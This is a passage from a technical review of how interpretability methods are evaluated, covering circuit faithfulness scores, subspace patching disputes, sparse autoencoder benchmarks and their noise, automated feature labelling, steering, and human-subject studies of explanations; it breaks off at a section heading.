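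A high average score can also hide poor results on the cases where an explanation would be most useful. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) reports that the hand-found indirect object circuit has a normalised faithfulness of 0.956 under mean ablation but reproduces only 15.2% of the model's errors. The circuit would therefore be of little help to an engineer who wanted to know why the model sometimes picks the wrong name.

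### When the worse circuit scores higher

The comparisons of equal-sized circuits by Geng and colleagues, mentioned earlier, test whether these scores put circuits in the right order. Size is held equal because a larger circuit may do better simply by keeping more of the model. Their yardstick, agreement with the intact model's answers (mistakes included) on 100 unseen prompts, is written Q. A pair is *misranked* if Q favours circuit B and the faithfulness score favours circuit W:

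Q(B) > Q(W) and F(W) > F(B)

Four tasks came from earlier research that had published circuits for them in language models: indirect object identification, Greater-Than (completing a year so that it falls after an earlier one), Docstring (completing the documentation of Python code) and Acronym. Ten more came from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers with known circuits. On Greater-Than, Q counts correct answers rather than answers that match the model's.

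In the first experiment, each candidate was a known circuit with anywhere from one component to 75% of its components replaced by components outside the circuit. On Greater-Than, the score misranked 4.4% of pairs of these altered circuits under resampling and 53.4% under zero ablation. In the pairs misranked under zero ablation, the higher-scoring circuit was on average 25.5 percentage points worse by Q.

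The second experiment used circuits found by four automated search methods. ACDC removes connections when doing so barely changes the output, EAP and EAP-IG estimate each connection's effect from gradients, and Edge-SP learns which connections to keep. The table gives the misranking rates for pairs of circuits found by the same method on the four language-model tasks, with the average loss in Q among misranked pairs in brackets.

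| Search method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8 points) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

The rates under resampling, from 13.2% to 24.4%, are the most informative because Q also uses resampling, so the two measures differ less. The losses behind these rates are small. With 100 prompts, three replacement prompts for each, and one answer per prompt, a loss of one to two points is about three to six answers out of 300, so chance probably accounts for some of the reversals. Others can arise because KL and agreement measure different things. If the intact model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.52 and "John" 0.48, a circuit that swaps these probabilities gives the wrong answer but loses only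 0.003 on the KL score. By contrast, a circuit that lowers "Mary" from 0.9 to 0.6 loses 0.23 even though it keeps the right answer.

Changing the scoring formula doesn't solve the problem. Geng and colleagues repeated the comparisons with logit difference and with probability difference. In 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons between discovered circuits on the language-model tasks, all three scores were higher for the worse circuit.

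They attribute much of the misranking to *context distortion*. Components inside a circuit still receive signals from outside it, and the test changes those signals. In the indirect object circuit, for example, a component that copies "Mary" may take some of its input from the prompt about Mary and some from a sentence about other people. Each signal occurs naturally in its own sentence, but the two may never occur together in ordinary use. A circuit can then score well because it handles the mixed input, even if it reproduces the model's behaviour less well than a competing circuit.

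To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which the loss in Q was at least half a point and the reversal appeared on both the validation prompts and the unseen ones. They restored the intact model's signals on some of the connections outside the circuits, trying up to 50 random selections for each pair. For 96 pairs, at least one selection gave the better circuit the higher score on both sets of prompts. For 60 pairs, it was enough to restore about 5% of the groups of connections they had defined, typically the inputs to a single component.

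This is strong evidence that the replaced signals affect the ranking, since the circuits stayed the same. It is weaker evidence that restoring signals makes scores more accurate. A ranking has many chances to change in fifty attempts, so it would help to know how often the same search turns a correct ranking into a wrong one. Geng and colleagues also warn that restored signals may supply information that the circuit couldn't compute, so they offer the procedure as a diagnostic, not a new score.

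Their measure, Q, is also subject to context distortion, because they compute it with resampled signals outside the circuit. The jump to 53.4% on Greater-Than therefore compares a ranking made with zeroed signals to one made with resampled signals, and by Miller and colleagues' argument these partly measure different tasks. Q also captures only agreement with the model's answers, which Geng and colleagues acknowledge is just one requirement of a correct explanation. On nine of the ten InterpBench tasks, the circuits that EAP-IG found had a higher average Q than the known mechanism, and on the tenth they tied with it. Because Q doesn't reliably rank the true circuit first, the study leaves open how often faithfulness scores misjudge mechanism, though it shows that they can misjudge behaviour.

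### The dispute over subspace patching

A component's activity is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a single piece of information may take up only one direction in that space. In *subspace patching*, an evaluator changes the activity along one direction and leaves the rest alone. If *a* and *b* are a component's activity on two prompts and *v* is a direction of length 1, the patched activity on the second prompt is

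*b* + (*v*·*a* − *v*·*b*) *v*

Replacing the signal along a direction inside a model can change the output as if some fact in the prompt had changed, even when the direction doesn't carry that fact. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed how in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, using a network with three hidden units. For an input *x*, the units hold (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is the third unit plus twice the second, which equals *x*. The first unit varies with the input but isn't connected to the output, and the second is connected to the output but is always 0, so only the third passes the input on.

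Patching from the input 5 into the input 1 along the direction midway between the first two units changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. The patch works perfectly, although neither unit carries the input to the output in normal operation. The first unit varies with the input, and the patch moves that variation into the second unit, which is normally inactive.

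They found the same pattern in GPT-2 on the indirect object task. They used an optimiser to search one layer for a direction that encodes which name comes first. Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, whereas replacing the whole layer's activity increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output, the reduction fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. They also patched along a direction in the residual stream, the running total that all components read from and add to. This reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to make the model prefer the wrong name on average, and the reduction was still 127.5% after the same operation.

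Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as facts about how the network represents information. They apply the removal test to the third unit of the small network, which everyone agrees is the one the network actually uses. Patching along what remains of that direction after the removal raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, so the correct unit fails the test.

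That figure depends on using the remaining direction at its reduced length. When the direction is rescaled to length 1, as the patching formula requires, it raises the output all the way to 5, and the third unit passes. But the misleading direction leaves the same line after removal, so it also passes, and the test can't distinguish the two in this network. Makelov and colleagues also concede that the example is artificial, since a different choice of axes for the hidden layer would make the misleading direction the real one.

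The case rests more on GPT-2, where the two teams' measurements largely agree. Wu and colleagues count the 46.7% effect as a failure to find anything because it changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. They note that a fall in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would register as an effect of about 50%. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to the same task, and that three with effects of this size would change the answer. Their better argument is that replacing all the layer's activity should have had some effect in the same direction if the layer normally passed on information about which name came first. The layer might contain two copies of the information that cancel out, but they consider this unlikely because the same would have to be true of many other layers.

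Later work extends the worry to other interventions. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many methods push a network's activity outside its natural range, and built synthetic cases where this activates hidden pathways that appear to confirm the researcher's hypothesis. Some departures are harmless because later components are unaffected by them. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that these are hard to distinguish from the misleading ones because nobody knows which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason.

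### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even a perfect score would identify the mechanism only if no other circuit could achieve it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) checked this in networks small enough to test every candidate. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many different circuits inside it reproduced the function without error, and a single circuit could be consistently interpreted as several different sequences of logical steps.

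In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for different circuits that perform the same task, penalising the reuse of connections the search had already chosen. For indirect object identification, they found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that both ranked the correct name above the incorrect one on every prompt. The circuits shared only 96 connections, compared with about 46 for random sets of the same sizes. Across 20 runs, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

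Chen and colleagues conclude that the model contains many mechanisms that can each support the task independently, but their figures suggest a more limited conclusion. When they removed the first circuit and kept everything else, including 1,193 of the second circuit's connections, accuracy fell to 46%, roughly the level of guessing between two names. If the second circuit were a working alternative, the model should still have been able to do the task. Either the few connections the circuits share are essential, or the second circuit works only when zeros replace the signals in the rest of the network.

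The criterion was also lenient, since a circuit only had to rank one name above another. Three connections alone were enough to do this on 86.7% of prompts. Chen and colleagues used a different search method, Edge Pruning, to compare two training goals. Circuits trained only to get the answer right overlapped by as little as 6.4%, while those trained to match the model's full output probabilities overlapped by at least 34%. A stricter test therefore rules out some of the alternative circuits, but far from all.

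A circuit's score can be a poor guide to how much it overlaps with a published circuit. *CircuitKIT* (2026) ran six search methods on the indirect object task. One found a circuit that scored perfectly under zero ablation but contained none of the attention heads (components that move information between words) in the published account. Another found two thirds of those heads but scored 0.217.

Circuits that look different may still perform the same computation. Makou and colleagues used a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D and later has to follow A B C with D. They extracted 75 circuits from five models, changing only how common the words were. The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, but each worked on the other's inputs. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.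 The method could also detect a real difference. In small networks trained to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, it found separate circuits that didn't transfer.

Circuits often fail to transfer between prompts that differ in more than word frequency. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared pairs of circuits found on variants of the same task, and the two circuits remained faithful on each other's prompts in only 43 of 136 pairs. "The circuit" for a task may therefore be several mechanisms that the researcher has grouped under one name.

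Results also depend on the level of detail at which a circuit is defined. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components change little from prompt to prompt, but also differ little between unrelated tasks. Circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but vary between its prompts.

Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of 12 selected neurons on two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* whose answer is "Scar". Copying in the neurons' activity from a question about the film's main character changed the answer to "Simba", and in one model, copying four of the 12 was enough. Across three models, the full set of 12 changed the preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets that shared no neurons could each change it alone. This was more common when the model's confidence in its original answer was low, though Yavuz chose the cutoff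 for low confidence after seeing some of the results.

The existence of other circuits matters only for some claims. Méloux and colleagues note that someone who wants to predict or control a model can accept any circuit that lets them do so, even if others exist. But a researcher who says that a connection plays no part in a behaviour because it lies outside the circuit assumes that there is only one circuit.

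## Scores for the features found by sparse autoencoders

A circuit made of neurons is hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to split a model's internal activity into features that they hope have one meaning each. They compare SAEs by proxy scores, and often justify a new SAE design by a small gain in one of these scores.

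### What training rewards

An SAE receives *x*, the list of numbers that makes up a model's activity at one point in a text. It computes *h*, the strength of each of its own features, and rebuilds the activity from those features alone:

*h* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ)

*x̂* = *W*ₐ*h* + *b*ₐ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which switches most features off. Every feature has a direction, stored in the decoder *W*ₐ, that it adds to the rebuilt activity when it is on. In the standard version, training minimises

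L = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*h*‖₁

Here ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² is the reconstruction error, ‖*h*‖₁ is the summed strength of all the features, and λ sets the weight of that sum. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the *k* strongest features.

Reconstruction and sparsity don't measure whether an SAE has found the features the model itself uses. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an SAE with unlimited features could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature at a time. It would have a separate feature for every possible input, so nobody would learn anything from it.

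The penalty can even favour the wrong features. Suppose a model represents "mammal" and "pig" by two perpendicular directions of length 1, *m* and *p*, so that its activity on a text about a pig is *m* + *p*. An SAE with the features *m* and *p* must use both to reconstruct this activity, at a penalty of 2. An SAE with a feature pointing along *m* + *p* can reconstruct it equally well with that feature alone, at a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. Training therefore favours an SAE whose "mammal" feature stays off for pigs. This problem is known as feature absorption. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that begin with S, which might fire on 95% of them and miss an arbitrary 5%.

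In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) measured how closely the reconstruction quality of SAEs tracks their recovery of the true features. They trained SAEs with 4,096 features on artificial activity built from 16,384 known directions. The true features overlap, occur together and form hierarchies, as "animal", "dog" and "golden retriever" do. Two scores measure how well an SAE recovers them. The *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC) is the average match between the SAE's directions and the known ones. *F1* measures how closely the times when each SAE feature fires match those of the known feature it most resembles. A perfect SAE scores 1 on both.

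Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick their active features one after another, reconstructed the activity best but did poorly on both measures. Matryoshka SAEs, which also have to reconstruct the activity from smaller subsets of their features, reconstructed it poorly but had the highest F1, about 0.88. Ordinary classifiers trained with the right labels had an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the activity contained the information needed to detect them. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, the Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activity better but recovered the features less accurately.

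### Scores beyond reconstruction

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs and released SAEBench, a suite of eight scores that has become the standard way to compare SAEs. Besides reconstruction, it includes five scores that people use as general measures of quality.

In *automated interpretability*, a language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a label for it. A judge model then uses the label to predict which of 14 new passages activate the feature. Four of them do, and the other ten are chosen at random. The score is the accuracy of these predictions, averaged over 1,000 features. If none of the random passages activate the feature, a judge that always answers "no" scores about 71%, so the useful range is only from about 71% to 100%.

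*Sparse probing* starts from a concept that people have labelled, such as whether a text is in French. The evaluator finds the *k* features whose average activity differs most between texts with and without the concept, and trains a simple classifier, or probe, on those features alone. High accuracy at a small *k* means a few features capture the concept.

*Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) starts with a probe that has learned the wrong thing. In one version, the evaluator trains it on biographies in which every professor is male and every nurse is female, so it can use gender to predict profession. The evaluator then sets the *N* features most associated with gender to zero and tests the probe on a balanced set of biographies:

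SCR = (*A*_ablated − *A*_biased) / (*A*_unbiased − *A*_biased)

Each *A* is an accuracy at predicting profession, and *A*_unbiased is the accuracy of a probe trained without the confusion. If accuracy rises from 60% to 70% and the unbiased probe reaches 90%, SCR is 0.33.

*Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) uses one probe for each of several classes, such as accountant, architect and dentist. The evaluator zeroes the *N* features that matter most for one class and compares the damage:

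TPP = average fall in accuracy for that class − average fall for the other classes

It is high when each class has features of its own.

*RAVEL* measures how edits to the language model's activity change its answers. The evaluator copies some feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan (the *cause* score) while still giving French as the language spoken there (the *isolation* score). The *disentangle* score is the average of the two. Sparse probing, SCR and TPP need only stored activity and probes, so a good result on them shows how the SAE arranges information, but not whether the language model uses it that way.

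In the usual range of sparsity, Matryoshka SAEs came first on five of the eight scores, although two other designs reconstructed the activity better. Karvonen and colleagues concluded that researchers should look at many scores without merging them into one. That advice is sensible only if the individual scores can rank SAEs, and a later audit found that several of them often can't.

### How large a difference has to be

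*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested the SAEBench scores by scoring the same SAE repeatedly, scoring SAEs throughout their training, and comparing scores with known features on artificial data. It also tested *sae-probes*, which is based on *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). This version of sparse probing uses 113 datasets instead of five and tunes each probe by cross-validation.

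Chanin ran each evaluation five times, with different random seeds, on an SAE with about 65,000 features trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B. Since the SAE never changed, any spread in the results is noise. In the table, *k* is the number of features a probe may use, and "top-50" means the evaluator zeroed 50 features.

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
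| sae-probes, *k* = 1 | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, *k* = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL disentangle | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, *k* = 5 | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, *k* = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| SCR top-10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR top-500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
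| TPP top-50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP top-500 | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

The last column applies when a researcher scores two SAEs once each. If one score has standard deviation *s*, the difference between two scores has standard deviation *s*√2. Because Chanin estimated *s* from only five runs, the difference must be 2.78 times *s*√2, or about 3.93*s*, to pass a test at the 95% level.

Suppose that SAE A scores 0.12 on TPP top-50 and SAE B scores 0.07, each in a single run. These scores are not enough to rank the two SAEs, even though A's is about 70% higher. The difference between the scores has a standard deviation of 0.021 × √2, or 0.030, so the gap of 0.05 is only 1.7 standard deviations and falls short of the threshold of 0.083.

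Averaging over three runs of each SAE lowers the threshold to about 0.048 by Chanin's formula, and averaging over five lowers it to 0.031, so three runs would just be enough if the gap stayed at 0.05. They would show that these two SAEs score differently, but not that A's design is better, because retraining the same design with another seed also changes the score. The threshold also depends on the SAE. For one trained on Llama-3.1-8B, the standard deviation of TPP top-50 was 0.003, which would put the threshold near 0.012.

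### Scores during training

A low threshold helps little if the SAEs people want to compare differ by less than that, or if the score measures the wrong thing. To check this, Chanin trained four quite different SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and scored each at 28 points during training. The scores for reconstruction, sae-probes, automated interpretability and RAVEL disentangle improved steadily.

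TPP and SCR both fell during training for all four SAEs when the evaluator zeroed 50 or more features. With ten or fewer zeroed, TPP rose. At the standard setting of ten, SCR fell by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens for the two SAEs with the BatchTopK design, one of the most widely used. A researcher who trusted SCR would have stopped training those two SAEs early.

Chanin considers a score broken if it falls during training. That assumes training improves the features, which is uncertain because the training loss can reward feature absorption. Karvonen and colleagues had found that SCR also worsens for most designs as SAEs get wider, and suggested that larger SAEs split a concept into many narrow features. If longer training also splits concepts, a falling SCR may reflect a real change in the features. These results are therefore a strong reason to suspect the score, but they don't prove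 on their own that it is broken.

Chanin's other training experiment is closer to what researchers usually do. It compared four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in a single setting, each trained from three random seeds. For each of 34 metrics, Chanin calculated how much of the variation came from the setting and how much from the training seed or the moment of measurement. The setting's share exceeded 20% for only seven metrics. In simulations with pure noise, it exceeded 20% less than once in a thousand trials. Four of the seven metrics were from the suite's basic group, which mainly measures reconstruction, and the other three were sae-probes at *k* = 1 and *k* = 5 and RAVEL disentangle.

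On both SCR top-10 and TPP top-10, a different SAE scored best for each training seed. That happens about 38% of the time by chance, so it is weak evidence against either score. The failure of 27 metrics doesn't prove that they are bad either, since the four SAEs may be about equally good in the respects those metrics cover. Whether or not the metrics are bad, if someone trained each version only once, the winner they reported would depend mostly on the seed.

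The metrics broadly agreed on how to rank very different SAEs, with an average rank correlation of 0.44. For the four similar SAEs, the average correlation was 0.08.

### Comparing scores with known features

The artificial data of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso let researchers check some scores against ground truth. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these data, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity, and built artificial versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR. The test excludes automated interpretability and RAVEL because they need real language. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and MCC.

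| Score | Few features | More | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing for one known feature (*k* = 1, 4, 16) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing for combinations of known features, some outside the SAE's expected range (*k* = 1, 4, 16) | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| TPP (*N* = 10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (*N* = 10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

At *N* = 500, better SAEs tended to get worse SCR scores. SCR seems to work fairly well at the standard setting of *N* = 10, but 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than a perfect SAE that Chanin had built from the known features. TPP scores at that metric's standard setting were unrelated to MCC and had a correlation of −0.69 with F1.

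Which of the two kinds of test TPP fails depends on the number of features. With ten features, it improves during training but does not track the known features. With 100 or 500, it tracks their directions moderately well but falls during training. SCR tracks the known features with ten but does not improve during training, and it fails both tests with 100 or 500. Neither score passes both tests at any of these three settings, so Chanin's advice to stop using them seems right for comparisons between similar SAEs.

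The exact correlations are less reliable. On three variants of the artificial data, the correlation between SCR top-10 and MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, but each figure came from only five trained SAEs, so chance could have changed it a lot. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that results on their data carry over to language models because they reproduce familiar patterns, such as the success of Matryoshka SAEs. Some of that evidence comes from SAEBench, the suite they are auditing, so agreement between the benchmark and the artificial data can't fully validate either one. Real models may also have features that aren't single directions.

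### The case for sae-probes

Of the scores that go beyond reconstruction, sae-probes has the best record. It hardly varies between runs, it improves with training, and it separated the four very different SAEs most clearly. The spread between those SAEs was 5.4 to 6.6 times the variation between checkpoints, compared with 2.8 to 4.2 times for ordinary sparse probing and 1.8 times for automated interpretability. Chanin credits the larger number of datasets, which averages out the peculiarities of each, and the more careful fitting of the probes. If that is right, the same changes could improve other scores.

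The evidence that sparse probing on the 113 datasets measures the right thing is less direct. The artificial test used simple probing tasks made for the purpose, so its results support sparse probing in general but not these datasets in particular. Easy tasks also did little to distinguish between SAEs in that test. With 16 features, accuracy on single known features was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, while MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

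In another check, Chanin shuffled the decoder of a working SAE, so that each feature fired at the right times but added some other feature's direction to the model's activity. The sae-probes score stayed at 0.881 and the automated interpretability score at 0.790, because neither metric uses the decoder. RAVEL disentangle dropped from 0.697 to 0.290, and SCR and TPP fell to about zero. SCR and TPP can therefore detect a badly broken SAE even though they rank intact ones unreliably.

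RAVEL disentangle complements sae-probes because it tests edits to the model's activity and is just as repeatable. The score is steady partly because it averages the cause and isolation scores. Those have standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018, and if they varied independently, the standard deviation of their average would be about 0.013. It is actually 0.001, so a run that shows a stronger effect on the target must also show a nearly equal increase in damage elsewhere. SAEBench's version covers only cities and Nobel laureates, and its data are specific to Gemma-2-2B.

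Even together, the two scores cover only a small part of an SAE, because they depend on concepts that people have already labelled and most of an SAE's thousands of features don't match any of those concepts. Automated interpretability is popular because it can score any feature.

### Labels written by language models

In Chanin's audit, the automated interpretability score averaged over 1,000 features had a standard deviation of only 0.004. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* found poor consistency when it tested whether the same individual features keep scoring well. Both results can hold because errors on single features largely cancel in an average.

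The study used two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and four kinds of score. In *simulation*, the judge predicts a feature's strength token by token, and in *detection*, it only picks out the passages that activate the feature. *Fuzzing* tests whether highlighted words fit the label, and *purity* tests whether the strongest activations all match it. The researchers varied the text collection, which example passages were randomly chosen, the model that writes the labels and the wording of the labels, and compared the effects with those of switching between three SAE designs.

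For every score and both models, these choices together accounted for more of the variation than the SAE design did. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59% and the design for less than 7%. The design's share was largest for detection on Apertus-8B, where it accounted for 11% and the choice of text collection for 50%.

Detection was the most stable score. Its intraclass correlation was at least 0.82 when only the wording of the label changed and at least 0.75 (rounded) when a different model wrote the label, but at most 0.18 when the example passages came from a new random draw. A low value can also arise if the features are all about equally easy to label, because there is then little difference between them to measure. Either way, the problem is the same for anyone who wants to pick out the best features. The ten features with the highest simulation scores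 on the Pile and the ten with the highest on C4, two large collections of general text, overlapped less than chance would predict. With about 250 features in the pool, two such lists would have fewer than one feature in common on average by chance.

A feature's score can legitimately change between text collections. For example, a feature for programming terms should score poorly on Wikipedia. Differences in content are a less convincing explanation when the collections are as similar as the Pile and C4.

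Average scores are also less reliable for comparisons between papers than within one. On Pythia-160M, the mean simulation score for the same SAE ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 depending on the text collection. The study recommends that papers report the text collection, how they selected examples, the number of random draws, the labelling model and at least one measure of stability. Averages alone would not reveal instability, and the easiest way to check for it is to repeat the evaluation with new draws.

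### Readable features and steering

Researchers want readable features partly for *steering*, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activity to change what it writes. For example, strengthening a "cake" feature should make the model write about cake. If high interpretability scores predicted successful steering, they would have some practical value even without ground truth.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested this with 90 SAEs, covering three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. They took the interpretability score from SAEBench. To score steering, they had a language model rate whether the steered text expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently, then combined the ratings into a score from 0 to 2.

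The Kendall rank correlation between the SAEs' interpretability and steering scores was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Leaving ties aside, this means that the SAE with the higher interpretability score also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54 with about 50 active features, and fell to 0.18 with 160. Above 500 active features, it was slightly negative but indistinguishable from zero.

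Many features barely steer the model, and Wang and colleagues suspected that these were obscuring the relation between interpretability and steering. So they selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This raised the average steering score on Gemma-2-2B from 0.133 to 0.328. The correlation between interpretability and this improvement was −0.07, with an interval that included zero.

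They take this as a sign that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the features that steer most effectively. However, they correlated interpretability with each SAE's percentage gain, not with its final steering score. An SAE whose score rises from 0.10 to 0.30 after feature selection gains 200%, while one that rises from 0.20 to 0.40 gains only 100%, even though it steers better both before and after. The result shows that the interpretability score doesn't predict how much an SAE benefits from feature selection, but leaves open whether SAEs with more interpretable features still steer better afterwards.

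A weak relation is unsurprising because a feature's label describes what makes it fire, while steering depends on what its direction does to the rest of the model. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of informal research notes, describes two features that both fire on the word "green" and promote green-related words. When asked for the colour of grass, the model answered "Green". Suppressing one feature changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other left it unchanged.

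The researchers collected ten groups of three to five such lookalikes, in which only one feature affected the answer to a given prompt, and asked the language model Opus 4.7 to find it. They scored its rankings from 0, when the right feature always came first, to 1, when it always came last, so guessing would average 0.5. With only the passages that activate each feature, Opus scored 0.457. Its score improved to 0.381 when it also saw the later features that each one connects to, and to 0.355 when it saw the words each feature directly favours as well. The researchers used only ten groups and chose them because their features looked alike, so the near-chance result is weak evidence about features in general.

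The connections also explained the feature that had seemed to do nothing. It led mostly to features for colour codes. When the researchers asked the model for the hex value of green, suppressing the feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. A steering score based on questions about grass would have missed this effect.

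## Tests that rely on people

A feature can steer a model well even if nobody understands its label, so a steering score can't show whether an explanation helps the person who reads it. To find out, researchers ask people which explanation they prefer or trust, ask them to predict the model's output from an explanation (*simulation*), or measure whether people do a real task better with the explanation than without it.

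| What participants do | What a good result shows | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Rate or choose explanations | People find the explanation convincing | A familiar format, or agreement with what they already believed |
| Predict the model's output | People can anticipate the model on cases like these | The explanation gives the output away, or people guess the true answer and the model is usually right |
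| Do a real task | The explanation is useful to these people for this task | People follow the AI's advice more often, or look more carefully because there is more to look at |

### The same explanations under three measures

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, used all three measures on similar explanations. A mock AI judged whether fat made up more than a stated share of the nutrients in each of 24 photographed plates of food, and was wrong about a quarter of them. Each explanation either showed four similar plates or listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised.

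In the simulation experiment, 183 participants saw the true fat content and an explanation, either similar plates or an ingredient list, and predicted what the AI would decide. They were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation, and 62% of them preferred the similar plates. In the decision experiment, other people judged the plates themselves, and 65 of them had the AI's advice with explanations. Of these, 63% preferred the ingredient lists and 65% trusted them more. But when the AI's advice was wrong, participants answered correctly in 63% of cases with similar plates and in only 48% with ingredient lists. The simulation scores did not reveal this difference.

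The two kinds of explanation did not differ significantly in overall accuracy on the decision task, as simulation had predicted. The gap appeared only when the advice was wrong, which happened on only three plates per participant for each kind of explanation. But Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results, so chance is an unlikely cause. Those few plates also matter most if explanations are meant to help people catch an AI's mistakes.

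Buçinca and colleagues attribute the mismatch to attention. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's verdict, but when judging a plate they can ignore it and take the AI's advice. When 11 people were asked to think aloud while judging plates, eight preferred the similar plates, as most participants in the simulation experiment had. The group was small and mostly graduate students, but the result fits the idea that talking about an explanation makes people study it.

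### Predicting the model's output

A simulation test is useless if the explanation gives away the output. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) describes an extreme case in which a heat map highlights the upper half of an image whenever the model detects a bird and the lower half whenever it doesn't. Anyone who spots the pattern can predict every output without learning how the model detects birds.

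Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, combined four precautions:

- Participants studied explanations of some inputs and predicted the output for others, so no explanation could contain the answer.
- They made the same predictions twice, first after seeing examples without explanations and then after seeing the same examples with them.
- The model was right on half of the test inputs and wrong on the other half, so anyone who always guessed the true answer would score 50%.
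- Participants had to answer every question, so a method couldn't look good by covering only a few easy cases.

In a second version of the test, participants saw an input and the model's output, then predicted the output for an edited copy of the input. In the second round, they also saw an explanation before predicting. Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 answers from students with some training in computer science or statistics. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative and predicted from census-style records whether a person earned more than $50,000.

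Only two of Hase and Bansal's 20 comparisons were statistically significant. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11.3 ± 8.8 percentage points, and a method that shows the most similar stored example raised accuracy on edited inputs by 9.5 ± 8.6 points. With 20 comparisons, about one would have reached significance by chance even if no explanation had any effect. The other intervals are also wide, so some of the methods may help even though the study did not detect it.

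A true explanation may not be enough for people to predict a model's output. In one case, a model rated a film review as positive, and the explanation was a rule that named the word "bittersweet". The edited review replaced that word with "teary", so the rule no longer applied and participants could not use it to predict the new output.

Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. If these ratings reflected how useful the explanations were, people should have made better predictions after seeing explanations they rated highly. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, so there was no clear relation, though a modest one remains possible. Explanations that combined several methods were among the highest rated but did not clearly improve predictions.

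In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict how the language model GPT-4 would answer altered versions of yes-or-no questions. When participants could also read GPT-4's explanation of its original answer, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The accuracy gain was about 14 answers out of 700, which could easily be chance. Some of the extra confidence may have come from practice, since the explanations came in the second round. Still, an evaluator who had asked only about confidence would have concluded that the explanations helped a great deal.

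### When the correctness of the explanation is known

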